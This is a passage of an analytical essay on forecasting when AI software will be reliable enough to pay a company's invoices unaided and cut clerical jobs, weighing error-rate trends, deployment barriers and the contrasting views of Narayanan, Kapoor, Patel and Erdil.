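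- There is a 75% chance that by June 2029 the software will get fewer than 1% of all invoices wrong.
- There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 the company will pay simple invoices without anyone looking at them.
- There is a 50% chance that by the end of 2030 the company will employ eight clerks or fewer.

At either pace, the error rate reaches 1% before June 2029, so the remaining 25% in the first forecast allows for the trend breaking. The other two forecasts depend on guesses about this company's managers, and a forecaster who has met those managers should trust what they learned from them over any general trend.

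### Do errors really halve on schedule?

Long series of error rates measured the same way on the same job are hard to find. Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, which would mean its error rate halved every six to nine months. Translation software improved in jumps, such as when Google moved to neural networks.

The best-documented steady trend is the growth in the length of task an agent can complete. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a 2025 talk from a research centre at MIT, extrapolated from a doubling every seven months. It projected that agents would complete a full day's work half the time by early 2027, and at a higher success rate perhaps in 2028. METR already estimated the length for Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours in February 2026, so the projection was about a year too slow.

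If Ord's half-life model were exact, an agent's errors on short tasks would halve each time its 50% horizon doubled. At one doubling every seven months, those errors would fall a hundredfold in just under four years. But the model fits only loosely, and the tasks measured were mostly programming tasks.

The Princeton results are less encouraging. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put the rise in reliability at only five or ten percentage points over about 24 months. If a score rose from 75% to 85%, its shortfall from 100% would shrink by two-fifths, less than one halving in two years. But that score combines several measures and can't be read as an error rate.

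A trend can also flatten because engineers fix the common mistakes first. Suppose 4.9 percentage points of the software's 5% error rate come from ordinary mistakes that halve every six months, and the other 0.1 points come from strange invoices that never get easier. After two years the error rate would be 0.41%, compared with 0.31% if everything had halved, and the company might not notice the difference. After 40 months it would be about 0.15%, three times the strictest target, and it could never fall below 0.1%.

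Ponemon Sullivan Report's *As AI enteres the real world* (2026) argues that in driving and many other uses of AI, the first 99% of situations will be fairly easy and the last 1% very hard. But Waymo keeps its cars away from some of that 1%, and the invoice company could similarly send unusual invoices to a clerk, provided the software can recognise them.

Improvement is slower when a machine has to learn from real use and its mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much extra driving each improved version could do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a fault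 discovered only in real use, in which Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another.

Invoice software is closer to chess in this respect, since it can practise on years of old payments without losing money. It may still lack information that only the clerks know, such as which supplier always forgets to subtract a discount. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to be reluctant to share sensitive data, so software that improves at one company may not improve at the next.

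Fraud could reverse the trend. Criminals can study what the software accepts and design invoices to match, so its error rate might rise even if the software doesn't change. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks, so their results don't measure this risk.

Improvement can also be faster than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. But these forecasts were about what AI can do, and they all cover the same unusually fast period. The results are a reason to take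 the six-month halving seriously, but not to assume that companies will cut jobs as quickly.

### Signs that should change a forecast

A fall in human interventions per task is the most direct sign of improvement, provided the tasks stay the same. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. If a company gave its agents more checking and less coding, interventions per task would fall even if the agents had not improved.

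People also intervene less when they stop checking, so the invoice company should have an accountant examine a random sample of the payments that went through without intervention. If clerks handle fewer invoices each month and the sample contains no more mistakes than before, the forecaster should move the capability date earlier.

An insurer loses money if it misjudges risk, so its decision to drop an AI exclusion is better evidence about deployment than a software vendor's accuracy figure. Price matters too, since a company may keep its human approvers if removing them would double its premium. But an insurer may exclude AI simply because it lacks claims data, so a continuing exclusion is weak evidence of a high error rate.

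The time a company spends on review can help a forecaster tell why its clerks are losing work. If the company spends less time checking each thousand invoices and makes no more wrong payments, the software has probably become more accurate. If wrong payments increase as checking time falls, the company has decided to tolerate them. The clerks lose their work in either case, but only the improvement in accuracy is evidence that the software will soon be ready for companies with stricter standards.

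A law that requires a person's signature can change on a known date, often after months of public discussion, which gives a forecaster unusually good warning. A company can drop its own rules, such as requiring two signatures on any payment above $10,000, without telling anyone outside. How well a law protects jobs also depends on its wording. If it requires someone to sign each payment but not to examine it, one employee could sign a thousand a day and the other jobs would have no protection.

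### What forecasters still disagree about

People can agree about how quickly AI is improving and still disagree by decades about when it will automate jobs. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI catastrophe expect extremely capable AI soon but think it will take much longer to transform the world.

Narayanan agrees, in one sense, with people who say that artificial general intelligence is already here, because he thinks today's models already have its economic potential. But he expects realising that potential to take a couple of decades, and lists four barriers: reliability, fitting AI into existing systems, professional knowledge that the models lack, and regulation. He doesn't think the next model release will remove any of them.

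He uses reliability mainly to explain the present. He argues that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes are serious, and running without a person. Mistakes in paying suppliers are fairly serious, so on this view the invoice company must either keep its approvers or buy software built for that one task.

His longer forecast depends much less on errors. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and say the main limit is how fast people and organisations change. If agents stopped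 making mistakes tomorrow, they would have to shorten their forecast somewhat, but most of their reasons for expecting slow change would remain.

The comparison with electricity may overstate the wait for office work. The invoice company doesn't have to rebuild anything, and it could hand the whole task to a contractor that already uses the software. Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI in 15 months, although an AI company is the most likely place for that to happen.

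Narayanan's evidence on jobs is mixed too. In his July talk he described translators' employment as more or less stable, but his 2025 essay with Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. The description in the talk leaves out the jobs that were never created and the recent fall in the number of US translators. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) also call some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. That article is mainly a case for building more tools that help workers, so it is partly about what companies should do.

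Dwarkesh Patel used to be closer to this camp. In June 2025 he wrote that general AI was not imminent because models can't learn on the job as people do. On 13 November 2026 he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

He changed his mind mainly because of the speed of progress in mathematics and signs that AI is already accelerating AI research, not because agents had become dependable at office work. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at, since a researcher can try many ideas and measure which ones work.

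A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that this was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel (2026) accepts in his reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that current models are worse than people at almost everything and can't do his video editor's job. But he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to fix these weaknesses along the way. If he is right, today's error rates are almost irrelevant to a forecast for 2030. His essay gives little other reason to expect errors to fall faster than they have been.

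The main dispute is whether progress on work that a computer can grade will carry over to work that it can't. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between the two, and report that in their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Patel, responding to similar doubts, argues that methods invented for one purpose often work for others. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

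Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Patel. In a discussion published on 27 November 2026 (Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

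Erdil's main reason is his doubt that AI systems could keep improving themselves through many rounds with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Evidence that AI had produced several years' worth of progress without extra chips would resolve that doubt, but a fall in agents' error rates would not.

His dates have become much earlier. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes his older forecast of 30 to 35 years or more until AI transforms the economy, on the grounds that agency, or pursuing a goal through many steps, may be much harder to achieve than specialised skills. Agency in this sense overlaps with reliability on long tasks. The old and new forecasts describe slightly different events, so the size of the change is uncertain. His predictions for 2027 will be easy to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold in the large online shop Steam, and robots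 that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Patel and Narayanan might well agree on when software could handle the invented company's invoices, because a computer can grade most of that work. They would disagree about how long other companies would take to follow. A forecaster could test their views by recording, for each company, when the software first met the required error rate and when the number of clerks began to fall. Gaps of five or ten years would support Narayanan's view that adoption takes decades, while gaps of a few months would count against it.
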